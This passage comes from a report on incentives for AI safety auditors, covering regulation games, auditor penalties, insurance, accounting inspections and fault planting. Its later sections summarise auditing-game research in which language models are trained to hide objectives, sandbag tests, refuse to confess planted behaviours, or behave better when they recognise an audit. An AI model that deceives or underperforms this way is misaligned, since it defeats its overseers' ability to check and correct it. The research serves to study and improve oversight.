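Researchers who work with Han, one of Bova's co-authors, have since built several related models in which someone other than the government keeps overseers honest. These models use similar methods and share many authors, so their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation. They are more useful for showing which assumptions can be replaced.

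In *Trust AI Regulation?*, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. A regulator earns 4 when a user adopts the system, for example through taxes on sales, and enforcement costs it either 0.5 or 5. If users adopt the system regardless, regulators always do better by not enforcing. Adding a large enough reward for catching unsafe developers can produce the cycle of enforcement and neglect.

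The cycle ends if users adopt AI systems only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a regulator that neglects its work then loses the 4 it earns from adoption. When enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing the rules on safe developers and nothing by neglecting its work. Enforcement, safe development and trust then all become stable, even without rewards for catching unsafe developers. When enforcement costs 5, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing, so it stops. Users who insist on a good regulator then go without AI systems, including some that would have benefited them despite being unsafe.

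These users have the same effect as a vigilant payment, because a careless regulator loses money. The scheme works only if that money exceeds the cost of doing the work properly. The model assumes that users know which regulators are effective, which makes the scheme look easier than it is. The problem Bova addresses arises because the government doesn't know this, even though it has far more resources than an ordinary user.

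Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, ask where users might get the information. They add commentators, such as journalists, who investigate either developers or regulators. A commentator can pay for an investigation and be right, or guess and be wrong half the time. It gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when:

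(gain from being right + loss from being wrong) ÷ 2 is above the cost of investigating

With a loss of 1 and an investigation cost of 0.5, any gain is enough. With the same loss and a cost of 5, the gain has to exceed 9. A commentator earns this gain for correctly calling a system safe as well as for exposing an unsafe one, so it still has a reason to investigate when every developer behaves well. Real journalists seldom become famous for reporting that a product is fine, so their reward may be closer to a bounty for exposing unsafe products.

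In Balabanova and colleagues' model, when commentators reliably investigate developers, developers become safe and regulators stop enforcing because they are no longer needed. When commentators investigate regulators instead, effective regulation is stable under most conditions, unless it is very expensive and unsafe AI is still slightly useful. They conclude that the media can act as "soft" regulation if investigations are cheap enough. But investigating a frontier developer is expensive, and much of the evidence is confidential.

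Users can also check for themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who deals with the same developer many times, where trusting the developer means checking less often. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some check every time and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Others check every time until they have seen several good results in a row, and then only occasionally. Over 100 uses, someone who checks until the third good result and then one time in ten makes about 13 checks instead of 100.

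Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. For the third, the penalty for unsafe development must exceed the cost of safety, and checks must be cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. Without occasional checks, users face the same problem as Bova's auditors, because checking a safe developer costs money and finds nothing. Every unsafe developer whose system people use also incurs the penalty, whether or not an auditor finds the fault, so the model can't be used to work out how to pay auditors.

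All three models rely on users refusing unsafe products, but refusal can't protect people who never chose to use them. Hugging Face, for example, could not have prevented the break-in by declining to buy the agents that carried it out.

### When language models play the game

The models above assume that players copy whoever earns more. To see how other decision-makers might behave, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, 2025) had language models play the game from *Trust AI Regulation?*. Three copies of GPT-4o or of Mistral Large took the parts of user, developer and regulator. Each copy read a description of the game and its payoffs, then chose without talking to the others. Games lasted either one round or ten.

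The main result differed between the two models. In one-round games, letting users judge the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, even when regulation was expensive. It had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, where users refused to adopt the system and developers and regulators ignored safety. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

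Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, such as distrust of institutions. If so, the experiment is better evidence about those two models than about companies and regulators, who have real money at stake and more than ten rounds to learn. It still shows that conditional trust can fail to produce safe behaviour when players respond to something other than their payoffs.

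## What a missed fault costs the auditor

Bova assumes that the government discovers every fault an auditor misses. In practice it won't, so an auditor tempted to save money will consider both how much it could lose and how likely that loss is.

Let q now stand for the chance that the government discovers a miss. Suppose that companies are conditional, that low-quality auditors find nothing, and that the government judges auditors on each company separately. A low-quality auditor keeps its payment g unless the government discovers the miss, so it earns g × (1 − q) on average. A high-quality auditor deters the company and earns g minus the cost gap. Quality then pays when:

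g is above cost gap ÷ q

If the auditor also loses a further sum L whenever the government discovers a miss, quality pays when:

q × (g + L) is above the cost gap

Neither formula appears in Bova's paper, but both follow from its model. With the usual cost gap of 1, they give these minimums:

| Chance that the government discovers a miss | Payment needed if the auditor can lose only its payment | Further loss needed if the payment is 1.2 |
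| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 98.8 |

When the government discovers one missed fault in ten, it can either pay every auditor more than 10 per company or pay 1.2 and threaten a further penalty of 8.8. The second option is much cheaper, because honest auditors never have to pay the penalty and the government doesn't have to fund it.

In the formula, the expected loss stays the same if the chance of discovery halves and the total loss doubles. Real auditors may respond less to a rare, large loss, especially if they learn by watching one another. Suppose a careless auditor misses a fault in each of five audits a year, and the government discovers one miss in a hundred. The auditor has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a penalty. If it does, its competitors will see a firm that spends less than they do and has not been penalized.

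A government can raise q by remeasuring what auditors have reported, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, or by planting faults for auditors to find. It can raise L in several ways, mostly through law.

### Ways to make the auditor pay

The simplest penalty for missing a fault is taking back the auditor's payment, but the auditor then can't lose more than it received. It may also have spent the money by the time anyone discovers the fault. The government could instead wait several years to pay, though a small nonprofit would then need another source of money for its staff's salaries.

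A bond solves the collection problem because the auditor hands over the money in advance. Becker and Stigler discussed a version in which an enforcer posts a bond on taking the job, receives the interest on it, and gets the bond back on leaving with a clean record. If the bond earned the auditor no interest, an auditor that had to borrow 8.8 for two years at 10% to post it would pay about 1.8 in loan interest per audit, far more than the 0.2 that an honest auditor earns from a payment of 1.2. Even with interest, bonds favour large accounting and consulting firms, which can raise the money easily, over the nonprofits that do much of the work on frontier AI.

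Losing a licence costs an auditor its future profits. An honest auditor that makes a profit of 0.2 per audit would need to expect 44 more audits for its licence to be worth 8.8. With a payment of 2, its profit is 1 per audit, and it would need to expect only about nine. Generous pay therefore strengthens the threat of dismissal. But auditors would know that a government that had licensed only a few competent auditors might hesitate to dismiss one.

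A fine can be larger than any of these, but a government agency still has to discover the miss. Under civil liability, victims can look for it too, and they have their own reasons to investigate. Damages also grow with the harm. In comments on a draft report about frontier AI in California, the legal think tank LawAI argued that liability "scales automatically with the risk" (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). LawAI was writing about AI companies, but the argument applies to auditors too. LawAI would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate. An auditor might similarly persuade a developer to waive its claims, but it can't make such a deal with strangers whom the developer's system later injures.

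### Fines and honest auditors

In an appendix to the journal version, Bova adds a fine of 5 for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. Because a disaster reveals the auditor's failure, the fine eliminates low-quality auditing except where the risk of disaster is very low. In the running example, with a disaster risk of 0.6, a low-quality auditor pays an average fine of 3 for every unsafe company it passes. Bova also argues that fines for auditors could be much smaller than fines for AI companies, since auditors don't collect the large rewards of being first to develop a powerful system.

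According to the appendix, if high-quality auditors also run a serious risk of a large fine, probably nobody will audit. This can't happen in the model, because its auditors choose only between high and low quality and never leave. In the running example, when companies are always unsafe, a high-quality auditor misses 40% of them and expects 1.2 in fines for each company it audits. With its other losses, it loses between 1.5 and 1.8 per company. High quality is still the better choice in the model, because a low-quality auditor loses 3, but any real firm would find other work.

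The same difficulty arises with a less certain penalty. If q is 0.1 and the payment is 1.2, the fine has to be above 8.8 to make high-quality auditing worthwhile when companies are conditional. But any fine above 3.8 makes a high-quality auditor lose money when companies are always unsafe. Raising the payment to slightly above 1.4 removes the conflict, because the auditor can then afford the occasional fine for a fault it honestly missed. A government that wants heavy fines should therefore expect to pay its auditors more.

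Bova suggests that an auditor should escape the fine if strong evidence shows that it did everything it could and did not mislead anyone about how confident to be. This would punish negligence rather than every miss. It protects honest auditors as long as somebody can tell careful from careless work after a disaster, when the fault will probably look more obvious than it did before. Suppose the government catches 10% of careless auditors but wrongly blames 5% of careful ones. The payment then has to exceed 2 for a careful auditor to make a profit and earn more than a careless one, compared with just over 1 if careful auditors are never blamed.

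### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Courts in France and Germany spent years on a case of this kind. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law required an approved private body to certify the company's quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, which certified the system from 1997 until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

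TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. The certifier did not examine the company's purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many victims sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A court in Toulon found the firm liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the firm was negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to 20,000 women, or €3,000 each.

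The German courts were slower to hold the firm responsible. They asked the European Court of Justice what a certifier has to do, and in 2017 it ruled that European law imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read business records. A certifier had to take further steps only if it had evidence that something might be wrong. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In another case in 2020, it accepted that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages, and sent the case back to a lower court.

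TÜV Rheinland could afford to pay, and the fraud had clear victims and a clear physical cause. Even so, the Paris ruling came 24 years after the first certificate, and few managers think that far ahead when deciding how carefully to inspect a factory. The case also shows that liability depends heavily on an agreed standard of care. An auditor who follows weak rules may owe nothing when a fault gets through, and AI auditing has fewer settled rules than medical devices had in 1997. European regulators responded to the scandal by requiring unannounced inspections, which would probably have done more to expose PIP than the prospect of a lawsuit did.

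### When the harm is larger than the auditor

An auditor can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and the government learns of a miss only if it leads to a disaster, which happens once in a thousand misses. For care to make financial sense, the auditor would have to risk losing more than $1 billion. If it has assets of $20 million, carelessness costs it an average of $20,000 per audit and saves it $1 million. Increasing the fine from $20 million to $20 billion makes no difference, because the firm is bankrupt either way.

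To deter this auditor, the government would have to discover at least one in 20 missed faults without relying on disasters to reveal them. It could also penalise the people who did the work, who may care more about their careers than about the firm's assets. But that would make it even harder to recruit people who can already earn more at an AI company.

Bova points out that auditors may dislike a business in which a single failure to detect unsafe behaviour could ruin them. Firms that take the work anyway may have little to lose. Large fines could therefore discourage established firms that could pay them and attract small companies that are willing to go bankrupt.

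Waiting for disasters is also a poor way to learn whether auditors are any good. Bova raises the possibility that a government will find out too late to change course. With ordinary products, an early accident can lead to better inspections before many more people get hurt. If the first serious accident with an AI system is a catastrophe, penalizing the auditor won't undo the harm or improve the audits that came before it.

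### Making insurers bear the loss

Insurers have more money than auditors, and they charge for risk before anything goes wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes a law requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The essay presents this as an alternative to private verifiers that developers choose and pay, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital.

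An insurer in this position would have reason to hire auditors who find faults and to charge careless developers more, because it pays the claims if it insures a dangerous developer too cheaply. A developer would then pay for its shortcuts through its yearly premium, instead of facing a small chance of a lawsuit in the distant future. The government wouldn't need to discover which auditors had missed something, since the insurer would have its own reasons to check.

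Insurers may also pay for precautions that benefit several clients at once. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street saves money on all the houses. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise fund better tests, even if no single developer would.

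A related proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophic failures. The companies could then insure each other through a jointly owned insurer, as many of the largest US law firms do despite competing for clients. Each company would have a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety technology with them. It would also have less incentive to race, since it could no longer ignore a disaster at a competitor. But a pool of a few developers might not survive a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt one of them.

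The main objection to all these schemes is that insurers have limited wealth too. Suppose a missed fault has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so an audit certain to find the fault would be worth up to $50 million to society. An insurer that can pay out at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million, and won't spend more than that on the audit. It has a stronger incentive to find the fault than an auditor with assets of $20 million, but it still ignores 98% of the harm.

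Insurers also need to know how often losses occur and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that this information is missing for AI and that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The think tank wants the US government to start by building a database of AI incidents, modelled on the reporting system for aviation safety. This would help insurers price common failures, but it would help less with a disaster that has never happened or a single fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

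CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders together, like the one for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would cover the first layer of losses, and the government would help with losses beyond it. This might persuade insurers to stay in the market, but it would also relieve them of the losses that matter most for safety. The government would have to inspect developers or auditors itself, or make its support depend on good audits, to make up for insurers' reduced caution.

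### Inspecting the auditors

If penalties have a practical limit, the other option is to detect bad auditing more often. The United States has done this with financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Without waiting for a company to collapse, its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its conclusions.

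These inspections also address auditors' complacency under a vigilant payment when companies are always safe. An inspector who reads the auditor's files can find careless work even if the company did nothing wrong. If the inspector finds it with probability q, a high-quality audit is more profitable for the auditor when q × (g + L) exceeds the cost gap, whether the company is safe or conditional. However, the inspector must be able to recognise a good audit, which Bova assumes the government can't do.

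Researchers have had trouble measuring whether the inspections work, because every US firm that audits listed companies is subject to them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments don't let its inspectors in. Compared with auditors who could not be inspected, those who could be more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the inspections began.

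The improvement seems to extend beyond the audits that inspectors can examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors in 55 countries, looking at their clients that were not listed in the United States. A first inspection of the auditor improved these clients' audits too, on top of any effect the threat of inspection had. This suggests that inspections can change how a firm works in general, which would matter for AI auditors who also test systems outside the government's reach.

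DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined whether US audit firms became tougher after a bad inspection report. They studied audits of internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, for the fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each audit firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had found deficient work on controls. Their analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

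The predicted chance that a client would later receive an adverse opinion on its controls rose from 2.0% at firms with few deficiencies (the 10th percentile) to 5.2% at firms with many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions went to companies that were misstating their accounts at the time, and firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection reports afterwards. This suggests that firms were not simply failing more clients to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose after critical reports, which fits with firms doing more work, although the increase was statistically significant only among the firms that the PCAOB inspected every year.

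The penalties behind this improvement were fairly modest. Earlier research that DeFond and Lennox cite found that US auditors lost little market share after a bad inspection report, and auditors said in interviews that clients took little interest in the details. But bad inspections hurt individual auditors' pay and chances of promotion, and the PCAOB can punish both firms and individuals. A moderate loss that people expect soon may therefore work better than a ruinous one they don't expect.

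In the version published in 2017, the two researchers acknowledge that most earlier studies found little sign that inspections improved US audits. Many auditors also told interviewers that inspectors were criticising reasonable professional judgments. However, Aobdia found that inspectors were more likely to report deficiencies when a company later had to correct its accounts. This partly answers the auditors' complaint, because it shows that inspectors' findings have some connection with real errors, even if they are an imperfect measure of quality.

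Inspection frequency also seems to matter. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, a 2016 study of small and midsize audit firms, found more rigorous decisions at firms inspected every year than at those inspected every three years, and checked the result against firms that had switched schedules. Investors also appear to value the oversight. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the staggered introduction of inspections to show that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once oversight had begun.

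An AI auditor may do only a few large audits a year, so a government could inspect most of them instead of a small sample. But these audits would be harder to judge than financial ones. PCAOB inspectors can compare a financial audit with detailed accounting standards, while an inspector of AI audits would often have to decide whether the auditor had chosen the right tests for a model unlike any before it.

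Inspectors can also become less strict. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest US accounting firms was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, puts the probability that chance explains the latest overall fall at about 1 in 14,000. He calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate between 14% and 17%.

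The firms may have improved that much, but the fall came after the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Kramer suspects that the board or the commission removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits this is speculation. Audit firms can challenge a draft report before it is published, and both the draft and the challenge are confidential by law.

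## Testing auditors with planted faults

An inspector can tell from an auditor's files whether it worked carefully, but not whether its methods would have found a fault. An auditor that has deterred every company from misbehaving also has no record of finding faults to be judged by, and its staff may go years without seeing a real one. A government can deal with both problems by planting faults in some of the systems it sends for audit. It then knows what the auditor should have found, and the auditor's staff stay in practice even when companies behave well.

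### Paying for the right answer

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) showed how to base a monitor's pay on violations that the employer has arranged. Rahman's 2010 working paper introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the till herself, so she hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night and report any mismatch. Whether Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch or for reporting none, Bob can earn it without counting the money. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count the money.

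Ann's solution is to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose counting costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. If every right answer pays the same, Bob can report "no mismatch" every night without counting and be right nine times out of ten. Counting gains him only the tenth night's wage, so the wage has to be above 10 to make it worthwhile. Rahman's scheme is much cheaper because it pays more for the rarer answer:

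payment for reporting a planted mismatch = cost of counting ÷ share of nights with one = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

payment for correctly reporting no mismatch = cost of counting ÷ share of nights without one = 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

If Bob gives the same answer every night, he now earns 1 on average, whichever answer it is. If he counts, he earns 2 on average but bears the cost of 1, leaving him with 1 either way. Slightly higher payments make counting the better choice. If Ann takes money less often, Bob's average pay for counting stays at 2, but the payment for a planted mismatch has to grow. If she takes money one night in a hundred, that payment has to be 100.

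Bob never miscounts, whereas auditors miss faults even when they are careful. Suppose a careful audit finds a planted fault with probability p_h and never raises a false alarm. The same reasoning then gives:

minimum average pay per audit = cost of a careful audit × (1 + 1 ÷ p_h)

With a cost of 1, this is 2.67 at a detection rate of 0.6 and 6 at a rate of 0.2. Planted faults that careful auditors usually miss are an expensive way to motivate them, because careful auditors' answers are then little better than guesses.

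Planted faults also address the complacency in Bova's model, where careless auditors keep their whole payment once companies are always safe. If the government plants a fault in one audit in ten, a careless auditor can miss faults even when every company is safe. With a detection rate of 0.6, however, being careful prevents a miss in only 6% of audits, so the auditor has to stand to lose more than 16.7 for each planted fault it misses, about 14 times the payment of 1.2. A government would probably have to plant faults more often, or use the results to decide which auditors keep their licences.

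Ann's arrangement would suit AI audits only if the government also treated a confirmed report of a real fault as a right answer. Under the original arrangement, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the theft. This doesn't matter in Rahman's model, where Bob's counting deters theft, but AI systems have faults that nobody intended.

In the more general version of the model, an employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to be idle, and pays a monitor for reporting correctly whether the worker worked. Rahman notes that the employer loses work this way, and can avoid the loss by asking for something harmless instead, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. A government might similarly ask an AI developer to leave an unimportant document out of its records, or to put a fault in a copy of a model that nobody will release.

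The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the instruction was. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by speaking up alone. Strulovici (2021) is more pessimistic. In the model in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, each guardian watches the next, neighbours can make corrupt deals, and monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. A developer that helps to plant a fault in its own model knows the right answer and may want to share it with an auditor it finds easy to work with. It would be safer for an outside body to plant the fault without telling the developer's staff which copy has it.

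Versions of this scheme are already common. Rahman's examples include police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Another is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which mixes images of known quality into the ones it pays people to check.

### Why people miss rare faults

Pay is one reason inspectors find less when there is less to find, but rarity itself also makes targets easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become "disturbingly inaccurate" at spotting things that seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a game with 78 illegal items to find, players spotted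 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments on this effect. Miss rates typically rise from 10% to 30–40% or more as targets become rare, and professional radiologists and baggage screeners show the same pattern as beginners. The main explanation is that people demand more evidence before they say a target is there. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well, and they usually raise fewer false alarms. People may also stop searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many of the misses are hasty responses that people would correct if given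 the chance.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This remedy also increased false alarms.

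Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version closer to planted faults. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which had a T. In one condition, they mixed in 50 extra images that all had a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

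But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than it helped them find Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the planted letter but didn't examine more of each image. An auditor who often saw planted cases of deception might therefore get better at finding deception but remain poor at finding other faults.

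Airports have planted threats for years. Their Threat Image Projection software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they found it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take more training. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, an account by the agency that runs US airport security, says the images also keep officers "focused and attentive". Becker and colleagues treat that benefit as a possibility, since agencies have mainly used the system for training and scoring. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did no better than having two people check each scan.

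The students in Becker's experiment spent about three seconds on an image without a target. An AI audit takes days or weeks, so the effect may be weaker there because auditors have time to reconsider. It is most likely to matter when an auditor skims thousands of a model's conversations and nearly all of them are harmless.

### Planting faults in AI models

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in an AI model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed these games as a test of auditing methods. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to keep that goal secret. Three of four human teams found the goal.

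Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it had settled on an early guess. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read to decide which ones mattered.

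None of these results includes a false alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides one because it included honest models. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test, so that a model looks less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were honest, but two of them had harmless oddities that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four auditors had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

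The auditors had far more access than an ordinary user. They could read the models' answers, change any instructions, examine internal activity, and compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be honest. They had 160 working hours between them, about one week for four people. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but recommended the other as the only model fit for release, and they wrongly suspected all three honest models.

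In a second stage, the organisers gave the auditors 80 more hours and let them train the models, but did not tell them how they had done so far. The auditors caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model. But they became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught earlier and no longer flagged it. They ended with two of the five models right. Tossing a coin for each model would typically have given two or three.

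In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They used several training methods to plant 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's openly available language model, producing 56 models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular situations. They also trained all the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

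With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Success rates also varied with how the researchers had trained the audited model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

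| Game | Auditors and access | Planted faults found | Honest models wrongly accused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues, hidden goal | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found it | Not measured |
| Anthropic, same hidden goal | AI agent with conversation, training data and internal workings | 13% alone, 42% with many agents | Not measured |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | AI agent with many conversations | 7 of 10 | Not measured |
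| Taylor and colleagues, first stage | 3–4 people, 160 hours, conversation and internal workings | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second stage | The same people, 80 more hours, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | AI agent with conversation only | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | The same agent with its best tool | 58.0% | Not measured |

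### Comparing these rates with the race model

If the government slows caught companies to half the safe speed, an auditor in the race model needs a detection rate of about 0.38 to deter unsafe companies in Bova's running example, and about 0.61 to remove the whole dilemma zone. The AuditBench agent falls just short of 0.38 with conversation alone, but with its best tool it passes 0.38 and comes close to 0.61. On the hardest models, its average is 0.22, slightly below even the 0.24 that would be enough in the running example if the government stopped caught companies completely.

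These comparisons make the agent look better than it is, because it could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour in each attempt and succeeded if any one was right. A government could hardly justify slowing a company down because one of ten suspicions might be true.

The race model also assumes that auditors never accuse a safe company. In the first stage of the sandbagging game, the auditors accused all of the honest models and half of the dishonest ones, so a developer that expected a penalty for every accusation would have had a reason to prefer a dishonest model. In the second stage, they accused two of three honest models and one of two sandbaggers, which left the same incentive. Five models are too few to estimate either rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But the detection rates from the other games provide little evidence about deterrence until somebody also measures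 false alarms.

Small samples also make it hard to tell a good auditor from a poor one. Even if each team in the hidden-goal game had a 0.38 chance of success, at least three of the four would have succeeded about 16% of the time. Suppose a government plants faults and passes every auditor that finds at least half of them. With five planted faults, an auditor with a detection rate of 0.38 passes about 28% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.61 fails about 30% of the time. With 50 planted faults, each of these errors happens about 5% of the time. No auditor does 50 large audits of frontier models a year, but an auditor could work through 50 smaller test models.

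A more basic difference is that the unsafe act in the race model is a company's decision to skip safety work. That decision may leave evidence outside the AI system, such as missing test results or staff who remember an argument about the schedule. An auditor inside the company might find this evidence more easily than a secret preference inside a neural network, but the games test only the search for secret preferences. To test how well auditors detect skipped safety work, a government would have to plant gaps in a developer's records, much as Ann takes money from the till.

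### Why real audits may go differently

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model in a way that researchers can often read, while a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. The AuditBench agent also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know this and may stop after a reasonable search turns up nothing.

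Planted faults can also be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. The researchers who built the sandbagging models were trying to defeat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that accidental sandbagging might be easier to notice. If a model deliberately underperformed without being made to, its written reasoning might reveal the plan, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the planted sandbaggers couldn't do. Nobody knows whether detection rates in the games are too high or too low, and the answer may differ from one fault to another.

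A real model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied how easy it is to tell the conversations in an automated audit from real use. The audits averaged only 4.6% on its measure of realism, but 32.8% when the auditing agent had the instructions, tools and code that a company really uses. The models cheated on their coding tasks about as often in the more realistic audits, which is mildly reassuring because the less realistic ones had not concealed much of the cheating. The result is weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to behave well only when somebody is watching.

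The auditor must not be able to recognise planted faults. If they have a familiar style, an auditor can learn to look for that style and neglect other faults. Its score will then go up while its real audits get worse. Whoever plants the faults would need to keep inventing new ones and keep the old ones secret.

Most auditors have less access than the players in these games. Anthropic found that tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to finding the hidden goal. SecureBio also had only four days with an OpenAI model, much less than the 240 working hours in the sandbagging game unless its team was large. A detection rate measured with full access is therefore closer to an upper limit for an auditor who sees only what a customer sees.

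### AI auditors that share a blind spot

AI agents already do part of the work of auditing AI, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. If an agent comes from the same family of models as the system it audits, the two may overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability m. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always miss the same faults. Then:

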